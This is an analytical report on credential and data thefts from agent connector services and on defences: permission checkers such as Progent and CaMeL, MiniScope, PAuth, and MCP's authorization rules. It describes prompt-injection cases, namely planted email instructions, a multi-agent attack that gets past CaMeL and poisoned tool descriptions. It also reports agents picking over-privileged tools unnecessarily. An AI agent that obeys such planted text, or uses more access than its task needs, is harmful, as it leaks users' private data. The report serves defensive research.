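Deleting files promptly leaves less for a thief to steal. Team Cymru notes that many file transfer servers are meant to hold files briefly but still contain data from years earlier, and advises owners to remove it. BTW Media's *MOVEit and the file transfer trust boundary* lists short retention periods among the controls that mattered most in the MOVEit thefts. Neither source compares victims who deleted files promptly with victims who did not.

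The likely benefit of deleting files also depends on what they contain. Suppose a payroll company receives a staff list from an employer every week. If it deletes each list after two weeks, a thief finds two lists instead of the 104 kept over two years. But most of the same people appear on every list, so the number of people exposed may fall only by those who have left the employer. The same rule would protect far more people at a company that handles different people each week, such as one processing insurance claims. Deletion also works better against quick thefts, like Cl0p's from MOVEit, than against an intruder who stays for a year and could copy each file as it arrives.

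Deletion matters more for credentials, because a forgotten key can open a system that is still in use. Cloudflare did not ask customers to put secrets in support cases, but some did. It wrote tools to search the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It replaced them all between 26 and 29 August, at least nine days after the theft, and saw no suspicious use of any.

Given the delay, that outcome was fortunate, and it is weak evidence that replacing the tokens prevented anything. The thief may have had too much material from hundreds of companies to go through, or may have found that some tokens had already expired. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the thief had tested another customer's Cloudflare token, perhaps taken from a different Drift victim, and found it invalid. Cloudflare could replace the 104 tokens because it had issued them. Customers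 who had pasted in passwords for other companies' services had to change those themselves after Cloudflare notified them on 2 September.

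## Controlled experiments: what narrower agent permissions achieve

To test how well narrower permissions protect an agent from planted text, researchers have staged attacks on agents with simulated tools. Comparing victims of the published mass thefts cannot show this, because none of those thefts clearly began with planted text.

### The usual experiment

In a typical test, the user asks the agent to summarise the week's messages, one of which contains a prompt injection meant to make the agent forward private files. The researchers run the task with and without the injection, then repeat both runs with a defence in place. AgentDojo, a benchmark that many teams use, covers banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. *AgentSys* (2026), a paper on another defence, says that AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 attack tasks, and lists three standard measures. These are the share of tasks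 the agent finishes without an attack, the share it finishes during an attack, and the attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The measures need to be read together because a defence that blocked every action would cut the attack success rate to zero but leave the agent unable to finish any tasks.

### One request, step by step

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is a checker that sits between an agent and its tools. Its rules list the tools the agent may use and the values it may give them, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A logic program compares the old rules with the new ones. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, but any that add permissions need approval. The paper illustrates this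 with a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in a certain email.

1. The first rules permit a single search, for an email with that sender and subject.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting messages. These add permissions, so someone must approve them.
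3. The agent looks up the Slack name. The rules narrow so that it can post only to that name, and nobody has to approve the change.
4. The agent reads the 20 latest emails. One contains an attacker's instruction to send the inbox to an outside address, and the agent tries to obey.
5. No rule permits sending email, so the checker refuses. The attacker's text may also have misled the model that writes the rules, but its request for the extra permission would then need approval.
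6. The agent posts the summary to Slack and finishes the task.

In steps 2 and 5, the agent asks for more permissions because of something it read in an email, but only the request in step 2 is legitimate. An approver who refused all added permissions would stop the agent at step 2, while one who accepted them all would let the attack through whenever it fooled the rule-writing model.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent as if the user accepted every permission it proposed to add. With an agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, while the agent finished about as many tasks as before. The approval step gave no protection in these runs, so the low rates depend on the rule-writing model seldom adding a harmful permission. When a person reviewed every rule, no attack succeeded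 on AgentDojo, and only 6 per cent of the changes needed approval. Most of the failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools, and the team doubts that a person would have spotted them.

Even a 1 per cent success rate could matter to an attacker who writes to many agents, because sending more messages costs almost nothing, as Herley observed of phishing. If the AgentDojo rates held for 10,000 agents, the attack would succeed against 100 with Progent and 3,990 without it. Real numbers would probably be lower, since a benchmark generally places the planted text where the agent will find it while doing its task.

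### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

CaMeL, another defence, splits the agent's work between two models. The planning model sees the user's request but none of the emails or documents, and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent will call. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and can summarise it, but has no tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and can apply policies, such as refusing to send private data to someone with no right to see it. CaMeL would probably struggle with the request in the Progent example, because the planner cannot plan steps listed in an email it cannot read.

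Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, extended AgentDojo to groups of agents that delegate work to one another. Applying CaMeL to each agent separately reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

The researchers also built an attack that got past CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked one agent for job applicants' details from a database, then asked another to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained planted text, which did no harm in the first two agents because they treated it as data. But the coordinator put the summary into its instructions to the third agent, whose planner read the planted text as a request from its own user. The third agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. This is close to Hardy's confused deputy, since the third agent could not tell whose instruction it was following.

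Peters-Gill and colleagues then gave the agents separate channels for instructions and data, and no attack in the benchmark succeeded. The agents finished fewer tasks this way, though the drop was modest for the strongest models. The team ran CaMeL without policies on where data may go, so the results show how well it controls which tools an agent calls, but give little evidence about whether it would stop private data from leaking through a permitted call.

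### Newer attacks and less favourable results

Most of these benchmarks give the agent a new job, such as forwarding the inbox. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, instead falsified a detail of the job the agent was already doing. In one of their 90 cases, a buyer's dispute evidence lists a larger refund than the order record allows. The agent has to issue a refund either way, so a rule that permits refunds may let the wrong amount through.

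Across five models, 17.0 per cent of these attacks succeeded without a defence and 15.4 per cent succeeded with a defence that restricts tool calls, apparently Progent. Progent's rules can require a specific amount, but only if the right amount is available when the system writes the rule. A defence that detects and removes suspicious text worked better, cutting the success rate of direct instructions to 2.4 per cent. However, 12.1 per cent of false statements about the current situation still succeeded, probably because they look like ordinary evidence.

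This weakness is less serious for thefts involving connectors than for fraud. An attacker who wants a whole mailbox usually has to make the agent send it somewhere new, and a rule on recipients can block that. But if the task already sends data outside the organisation, changing the recipient would be enough.

In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), no attack from a selection of older cases succeeded, even without a defence, because the agent ran on a recent model. Progent's starting rate of 39.9 per cent on GPT-4o is therefore a poor guide to how easily the same attacks would mislead current agents. On newly generated cases, 17.5 per cent of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5 per cent with CaMeL, but CaMeL finished only 27.5 per cent of tasks. PromptArmor, which removes suspected injections from the text, let through 7.5 per cent of attacks and finished 90 per cent of tasks. The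 percentages for the new cases are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases. If so, CaMeL stopped two more attacks than PromptArmor but finished 25 fewer tasks.

| Defence | Test | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent | ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| Apparently Progent | Falsified details of the current task | 17.0% | 15.4% |
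| CaMeL on each agent | AgentDojo with several agents | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| CaMeL | Newly generated cases | 17.5% | 2.5% |

*INFUSE* (2026) reports another unfavourable retest, on agents that run commands on a computer. Progent reduced the number of finished tasks by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models tested for this. A CaMeL-style control barely changed the attack success rate. The researchers adapted both defences themselves, and their version of CaMeL left out the quarantined model and the software that runs the plan. The results are therefore weak evidence against the original CaMeL, but better evidence that a defence can lose much of its value when moved to a different kind of agent.

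*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also reports that there is no agreed way to score such defences. It recommends counting wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. By that standard, Progent does well in its own tests, but its performance elsewhere is uncertain. CaMeL blocks attacks more consistently but may stop too much useful work.

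### Working out the least permission a task needs

Progent and CaMeL restrict what an agent does with the access it has. MiniScope, by Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), asks how little access to request in the first place. It reads a service's published list of OAuth scopes and the methods (individual operations) that each one permits. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers it:

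minimise the sum of cost(s) × x(s) over all scopes s

Here x(s) is 1 if the user grants scope s and 0 otherwise, and at least one granted scope must cover each planned call. The weight of a scope is the number of methods it permits. Choosing the scopes requires a calculation because they overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, an app can get permission for 24 of the 37 methods in more than one way.

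The researchers generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. When language models chose the permissions themselves, commercial models found the least-privileged set 70 to 83 per cent of the time, and open models 20 to 34 per cent. MiniScope added 1 to 6 per cent to the time each task took. The researchers also checked the connectors in ChatGPT and Claude and found six that requested more permissions than their advertised tools needed.

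| Connector | Methods its permissions allowed | Methods allowed by the least sufficient permission |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

The ChatGPT connectors for Gmail and Google Calendar offered only read functions but had permission to change and delete data. The extra Google Drive scope in Claude was optional. These findings date from 2025, and both companies may have changed their connectors since.

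Counting the methods a scope permits is a crude measure of its risk. By that count, the scope for reading only public calendar events is broader than the scope for reading all events, although the second is more useful to a thief who wants private information. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) raises the related question of whether a single least permission always exists. For example, an agent could look up an appointment using a scope that lets it read every calendar, or one that lets it read and change only the calendar containing that appointment. Which scope is narrower depends on whether the owner fears disclosure or tampering more.

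Zhu and colleagues measured excess permission but did not stage attacks. They acknowledge that MiniScope cannot stop an attacker who misleads the agent into misusing permissions it already has. For example, an attacker could still trick an agent that is allowed to send mail into sending it to the wrong person.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, which authorises a single task instead of a type of action. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her balance at one bank from her account at another. Each bank receives the request and works out which call to expect. The first bank signs the balance so that the agent cannot alter it on the way to the second. If the balance is 400 dollars, the second bank accepts a transfer of 100 and asks the user about a transfer of 101. In the team's tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634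 altered calls.

These are the best results of any defence here, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers wrote the altered calls themselves and assumed that the user's request was unambiguous. Each service would also need a language model to interpret requests. The user in the Progent example asked the agent to do whatever an email said, so PAuth would probably have to interrupt her with questions.

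### Whether agents choose the weaker tool

Narrow permissions would matter less if agents always used the least powerful tool that could do the job. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three less powerful tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could complete it. The researchers sometimes made the less powerful tools fail with errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection.

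Six of the models used a more powerful tool too soon in over 30 per cent of cases, and the worst, Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9 per cent. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. The behaviour became more common after failures. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five cases, after trying one modest tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. This is understandable, since a person whose calendar search kept failing might also use the administrator's account, but it means that agents are most likely to use powerful tools unnecessarily when something has already gone wrong.

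A later experiment, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), ran the same tasks on eight models and stated in each tool's description how powerful it was. This cut the use of tools more powerful than the task needed by up to 19.3 percentage points, halving the rate in that case. Irrelevant information in the same format did not help. For most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a more powerful tool until the agent had tried all the less powerful ones. Labels take little effort and are probably worth adding, but leaving a powerful tool unconnected prevents the agent from misusing it.

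### Poisoned descriptions in seven clients

In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) connected the November 2025 versions of seven MCP clients to servers with four poisoned tool descriptions. The descriptions were designed to make the agent read private files, record the user's activity, show a deceptive link, and run a program from the internet.

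| Client | Safe | Partly safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Five of the clients did not check descriptions before passing them to the model, and the other two checked only partially. When a client resisted, it was often because the model refused. The team concludes that the choice of client matters more than the model, but the experiment does not separate their effects well. Four clients used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for at least some tests, while Cursor chose among several models by default. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test only because they run in a text terminal, which the researchers say cannot show such a link.

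Kraishan's search of the official registry found no poisoned descriptions, so this attack seems to be much rarer in use than in the lab. The experiment is more useful as a warning about relying on users to notice an attack. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed everything the agent was about to send, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values, so stolen data could be hidden.

### How people answer permission prompts

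Several of these defences depend on a person to refuse the wrong request. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents working with users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session, a problem security researchers call approval fatigue. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do.

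Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people are better protected from overreach if they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group reviewed every action, another reviewed only the actions that a model had flagged, and the third began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

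| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model flags some actions | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The people with rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. That rate is high partly because people who had chosen "never" for private data weren't asked about it. But 31 of the 35 people with rules saw the prompt for the lounge pass, and 61 per cent of them approved it, against 32 per cent of the people who had to approve or reject every action. They may have felt that their rules were already protecting them.

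Participants were not risking their own money or messages, and most of the unrequested actions looked helpful, so the study probably overstates how often people would approve something plainly harmful. Yan also assigned some later participants to the rules group without randomising. Even so, people who reviewed every action in a session of about 11 minutes let through 40 per cent of the unrequested ones. They did better than the careless approver in the Progent tests but much worse than the reviewer who stopped every attack.

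### Why stolen tokens bypass these defences

All of these attacks either reach the agent through text or test how it uses the tools it is given. The thieves who took tokens from connector services, as at Drift and Composio, did not need to persuade an agent. Progent checks the agent's calls and CaMeL controls its plan, but a thief who copies a token can call the mail or sales service directly, bypassing both.

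MiniScope keeps users' real credentials from the agent by storing them itself. It gives the agent a session token that works only through MiniScope, checks each call, and then attaches the user's real credential. A thief who stole the session token would face the same checks as the agent. But a thief who broke into MiniScope's store could use the real credentials with whatever scopes the outside services had granted, because MiniScope enforces its narrower limits only in its own software.

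A narrower scope at the outside service would restrict both a misled agent and a thief, but how much it helps depends on what the thief wants. Reducing ChatGPT's Gmail connector from 50 methods to 32 would prevent someone with a stolen token from deleting or changing messages. The thief could presumably still read the whole mailbox, which is all that data-theft extortion requires. To protect against that, the token would have to cover fewer messages as well as fewer actions.

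PAuth comes closest to that, because the outside service checks every call against a task the user has submitted, and no permission remains when the task ends. A thief with the agent's credentials should be able to do little beyond the tasks in progress. Sharma and colleagues designed PAuth for agents that an attacker fully controls, but their 634 calls were altered versions of legitimate tasks, and they did not simulate the theft of a store holding many customers' credentials. As with the narrow tokens that Fernandes and colleagues proposed for IFTTT in 2018, every connected service would have to adopt PAuth, which is a practical obstacle.

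## Permission rules for agent connectors and the evidence for each

PAuth would work only if every connected service changed its software. For now, connector developers work under MCP's authorization rules, which its maintainers have revised four times since the protocol launched in November 2024. These rules cover how a client gets a token for a tool server and what the server must check before accepting it.

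### How MCP's rules developed

The first version had no authorization rules. According to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*, people at first downloaded tool servers and ran them on their own computers, which strangers normally couldn't reach. Once servers were remote, anyone could call one unless its developer had created a sign-in for it.

In March 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) project added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, which gave servers a standard way to refuse callers without a token. But each tool server also had to sign users in and issue the tokens, so anyone publishing a simple calendar tool had to build a sign-in system first.

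The June 2025 revision moved that work to a separate authorization server, according to a summary by Parecki (2025), who helps write the OAuth standards. A company could then use its existing sign-in system. The revision also tied each token to one tool server. The client names the server it wants a token for, and every server must reject tokens meant for another. Without that rule, someone running a malicious calendar server might take the token it received and use it at the mail server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that the rule depends on the authorization server being able to record a token's intended recipient.

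The November 2025 revision changed how clients can identify themselves to a sign-in service that has no record of them. MCP had let such clients register themselves automatically, the feature behind the most common flaw in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), a client can instead use a web address as its identity. The sign-in service fetches a document from that address that lists the client's name and where it may receive sign-in results. An attacker who poses as a known company can no longer have the results sent to the attacker's own website.

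Impersonation is still possible on the user's own computer. Many desktop programs receive the sign-in result at a local address, and the sign-in service can't verify which program is listening there. The rules require the approval page to show where the result will go, which helps only if the user reads it. An attacker can also set up a new website and truthfully give its address as the client's identity. Each sign-in service sets its own policy on accepting unknown clients.

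The July 2026 revision added a check against mix-up attacks, in which a malicious sign-in service gets a client to send it a one-time code that an honest service issued. According to Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening*, agents are more exposed to this than most programs because one client may deal with a dozen sign-in services at once. The client must now compare the name attached to the code with the name of the service it meant to use. But the rules only recommend that sign-in services attach their names, and a client may accept a code without a name if the service has never advertised that it attaches one. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* states that the check gives no protection when an honest service leaves its name out.

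The project also formally deprecated automatic registration in July, though the feature will keep working for at least twelve months. Tabata (2026) observes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of the July changes introduced a new idea, because OAuth systems had dealt with the same problems for years.

After four revisions, authorization in MCP is still optional, and its tokens are still bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy. The revisions mostly protect tokens while a client is obtaining or presenting them, but in the Drift and Composio thefts, attackers took tokens that a company had already stored. The rules require clients and servers to store tokens securely but don't specify how.

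### What NSA, OWASP and NIST add

NSA (2026) released its information sheet on MCP (U/OO/6030316-26) on 20 May 2026, the day before the theft from Composio. NSA's main criticism is that the protocol leaves security to developers. Many omit sign-in, and those who include it often don't separate permission to read from permission to change or delete. After a user approves a server, it can often gain new powers without further approval. In a demonstration NSA cites, a tool server showed a harmless instruction at installation and later replaced it with one that made the client expose the user's WhatsApp messages.

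NSA also writes that the core specification does not require any management of a token's lifetime. That is slightly too harsh, because the November 2025 rules already required sign-in services to rotate refresh tokens for programs that cannot store a secret securely. NSA is right about access tokens, since the specification still only recommends that they be short-lived. The July revision addressed another NSA concern, session hijacking, by removing sessions from the protocol. Servers that need to remember something between calls now issue an identifier, which they must not accept as proof of who is calling.

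NSA's recommendations go further than the protocol. They include running each tool in isolation, logging every call with the identities involved, signing sensitive messages, and limiting outgoing traffic to listed destinations. NSA also advises organisations to scan their networks for open tool servers. Such a scan would probably have found the server that the Chainstack intruder reached from inside the network without needing a credential.

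The July revision makes some of this filtering easier. Each request to a remote server now carries the tool's name in a header, and the server must reject the request if the header and the message do not match (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway can therefore refuse any tool that is not on a list from the header alone. This is similar to the filter of permitted web paths that Team Cymru recommends for file transfer servers.

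NSA and the protocol's maintainers differ most over where private data should go. NSA advises always preferring a local server for private data, which would avoid shared custody. The maintainers designed the July revision largely to help remote servers handle more traffic. Local servers are also risky, because the fake trading servers that Apiiro found on GitHub ran on their victims' computers. NSA therefore advises organisations that audit code to apply their strictest review to tool servers.

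OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has a beta version of a top ten list for MCP. Mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets come first and the gradual widening of scopes second, which fits the case reports. Tool poisoning comes third, although Kraishan found no example in the official registry. The order is a judgement about danger, so it may not match how often attacks happen. The NSA also draws on OWASP's older work when it compares MCP's way of passing structured data with unsafe deserialisation, which OWASP listed in 2017 and which let attackers into GoAnywhere and Windchill.

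NIST, the US standards agency, has so far published more questions than rules on agent identity and authorization. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026) was open for comment from February to April. Its questions include what new problems agents bring compared with other software and which standards people already use to manage agents' identities. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST has published a summary of them and now takes comments continuously. Organisations choosing permissions this year will have to do so before NIST has answered these questions.

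### Nine rules compared

The table treats misled agents and thieves with copied tokens separately, because few of the rules work equally well against both.

| Rule | Effect on a misled agent | Effect on a thief with a copied token | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scopes | Fewer possible actions | Prevents changes more than reading | Experiments |
| Short-lived tokens | None | Access ends at expiry | Cases of old credentials that still worked |
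| Tokens bound to their holder | None | The copy fails elsewhere | Comparison, for a similar measure |
| Separate identity for each user | Reaches one user's data | Reaches one user's data | Cases |
| Token storage apart from tool execution | Cannot reveal the token | None once copied | Cases where it was missing |
| Customer-held keys | None | None once copied | Expert opinion |
| Caps on records read | Smaller loss | Smaller loss if the outside service counts | Arithmetic, and a case where it was missing |
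| Approval for risky actions | Blocks some attacks | Little or none | Experiments |
| Rehearsed revocation | Little | Access ends sooner | Cases, for revocation itself |

### Narrow scopes

Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a tool server should answer a request that has no token with the scopes the request needs, and the client should ask for only those. If the agent later tries something that needs more, the server replies with the missing scope and the client asks the user for a wider token. A user whose agent only reads files would not be asked for write permission until the agent tried to write.

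Two details weaken this arrangement. If the server's reply lists no scopes, the client asks for every scope the server has published. When a client asks for a wider token, it should also request every scope it requested before, so that earlier work does not break. The token therefore gains scopes with use, and after a few months an agent may hold nearly all of them. An owner can counter this by periodically disconnecting the agent, revoking its token, and starting again.

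Narrow tokens require more prompts, which people tire of. But according to the Model Context Protocol project's guidance, revoking a narrow token should interrupt a single task, while revoking one that permits everything disrupts all of the user's work.

The experiments with Progent and similar defences support using narrow permissions to limit misled agents, at least when the attack needs an action outside the task. The evidence is weaker for stolen tokens. No published account of a theft describes a narrow scope stopping the thief, and the Drift thief needed only to read data. However, the thefts at Defang and Railway show that overly broad credentials are dangerous.

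### Short-lived tokens

An access token that expires after an hour is of little use to someone who finds it in a log the next day. However, the issuing service has to renew short-lived tokens constantly, and an agent whose task runs for days also needs a refresh token. If the connector service stores both kinds of token together, a thief will take both.

Rotating refresh tokens can also reveal a theft, because if the thief and the rightful client both try to use the same token, the second attempt shows that it was copied. But MCP does not require connector services to rotate tokens, even though they hold the most, because they can normally keep a secret of their own. An intruder who steals the tokens may steal that secret as well.

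The Klue intruder got in with an old testing credential, which expiry would have blocked. At Cloudflare, the Drift thief did the final copying too quickly for any realistic token lifetime to prevent it, but an hour-long token without a refresh token would have cut short the days of preparation beforehand.

### Tokens bound to their holder

MCP ties a token to the server that should receive it, while Okta recommends binding a token to its holder, the program that should send it. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* sets out one method for this, in which the sign-in service links the token to the public half of a key pair and the program uses the private half to sign a short proof for every request.

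Every service that accepts DPoP tokens has to check the proofs, and the program has to guard its key. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, claims in the subtitle of *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) that the method turns token theft into "a non-event". This overstates the protection, because an intruder who runs code inside the connector service, as one did at Composio, may be able to use the key without copying it.

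The best evidence for holder-bound tokens is indirect. In the Drift theft, Okta's list of permitted network addresses served the same purpose by making a valid token useless from any other address. Holder-bound tokens would suit customers whose connectors have no fixed addresses, which was the problem with Composio's hurried address limits.

### Separate identity for each user

Unlike a shared API key, separate sign-ins let a tool server check what each employee is allowed to see, and the logs show who made each request. However, every employee must approve every connection, and the connector service stores more tokens. An optional MCP extension called Enterprise Managed Authorization lets a company's sign-in system approve connections for its staff. Employees then see fewer approval prompts, but the sign-in system becomes a more valuable target.

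Client programs need separate identities too. Some tool servers use one identity at an outside service for all the clients that connect through them. The outside service then cannot tell a new client from one the user has already approved, so it may skip its approval page even when the new client belongs to an attacker. The Model Context Protocol project's guidance therefore requires these servers to ask the user to approve each new client.

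Two cases support the rule, though neither tests it. Each token stolen from Mittwald gave access to only one customer's projects, while credentials from Qubole's single account gave access to several customers' accounts. Separate identities offer little protection, however, if a thief takes the entire credential store.

### Token storage kept apart from tool execution

Tools often run code that outsiders can influence. If a separate service attaches the token to each request, as in MiniScope, that code never holds the token, so an attacker who takes control of the code has no token to copy.

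The extra service takes work to build, delays each call a little, and becomes the obvious target. An intruder could still send requests through it, but the service could limit and record them. The same is true of moving MOVEit's file decryption to a second machine.

The evidence comes from companies that lacked enough separation, such as CircleCI and Railway. Their cases help explain how the thefts became so large, but neither is an example of a separate store stopping an intruder.

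### Customer-held keys

A connector service can encrypt each customer's tokens with a key that the customer keeps in its own system. The service must then request the key or a decrypted token whenever an agent needs to act. The customer has its own log of these requests and can refuse them without waiting for the service to disclose a breach.

Someone at the customer has to run the key system, and agents stop whenever it goes down. Because agents work at night, the system must answer requests automatically, so it will also answer an intruder who controls the connector service. It protects against a thief who copies a backup or a database, but only modestly against one who stays inside the running service.

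This is the least tested of the nine rules. The closest experiment, the IFTTT prototype that kept broad tokens on users' phones, measured the delay but not how such a system performs in a real break-in.

### Caps on records read

A cap limits how many records a token can fetch in a given time. Suppose a company keeps 300,000 customer records in a sales database, and a thief has one token that can read them all. At 100 records a second, a script copies the whole database in 50 minutes. With a cap of 1,000 records an hour, the loss is:

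records lost = the smaller of 300,000 and 1,000 × hours of access

The Composio attack lasted about 8 hours, and the Drift thief was active for at least 10 days (240 hours). Neither attack involved this database, so only the durations come from these cases.

| Limit | 8 hours, as at Composio | 10 days, as at Drift |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 300,000 (100%) | 300,000 (100%) |
| 1,000 an hour | 8,000 (2.7%) | 240,000 (80%) |
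| 1,000 an hour and 3,000 a day | 3,000 (1%) | 30,000 (10%) |

The hourly cap protects 97 per cent of the records in the short attack but only a fifth in the long one. It stretches the copying from 50 minutes to 300 hours, or 12.5 days, which is only slightly longer than the 12 days that passed before Salesloft cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens. An hourly cap therefore needs either a second limit over a longer period or someone who notices the copying. Few employees read 1,000 records every hour through the night, so an alarm on that pattern should be easy to set. Cancelling the token after one day would limit the loss to 24,000 records, even in the Drift case.

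Percentages of records may overstate how well the cap works. The Drift thief was looking for passwords and keys, and a thief who can search before copying will take the most useful 8,000 records first. A thief with ten stolen tokens for the same database would also be able to copy ten times as many records, unless the company also counts total reads across all tokens.

The outside service has to enforce the cap on bulk access, because a cap in the connector's own software would restrain a misled agent but not a thief using the stolen token elsewhere. Legitimate bulk work, such as backups and yearly reports, needs an exemption, and thieves will have more reason to steal a token that has one.

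No experiment or comparison of victims measures how much loss caps prevent. The NSA recommends content length checks and rate limits, among other filters on tool output, but this is expert opinion. The most relevant case is the WorkOS breach, where nothing limited the rate of requests.

### Approval for risky actions

Asking a person before an agent deletes, pays or sends something can stop a misled agent. The July revision gives tool servers a standard way to do this. The server pauses the call and returns a question, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. The server may ask only while it is handling a request, so users should not see unprompted questions. Supabase, which hosts databases, told the Model Context Protocol project that it wants to use this to confirm queries that would delete data.

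This does not stop a thief who has the token, because the client supplies the answer and the thief, now acting as the client, can approve its own request. To prevent that, the outside service would have to reach the owner by another route, such as her phone.

Even with an honest client, the protection depends on the person reviewing its actions. Review worked much better in the Progent tests, which asked for few decisions, than in Yan's experiment. It is reasonable to guess that fewer prompts produce better decisions, though the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it. That guess is a reason to save approval for actions that are hard to undo, but lists of such actions seldom include reading.

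### Rehearsed revocation

In a rehearsal, a company picks a few connections, cancels them at the services that issued the tokens, and times the process. It then checks that the old tokens fail, as Hyperagent did after the Composio breach, and records what stopped working. The rehearsal causes some planned disruption, which increases with the number of services because each has its own way of cancelling.

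Composio could have learned from a drill which keys and tokens it was unable to cancel itself, and customers could have had instructions ready. This is an inference from one unrehearsed response, because nobody has published a comparison of companies that do and don't rehearse.

Rehearsal shortens only the time after someone has noticed a theft. At Drift, most of the 12 days probably passed before that point, so rehearsal would have changed little. It is more useful alongside a cap, which limits how many records a thief can take in each hour of delay. In the example database, a drill that cut the response from 24 hours to two would save 22,000 records.
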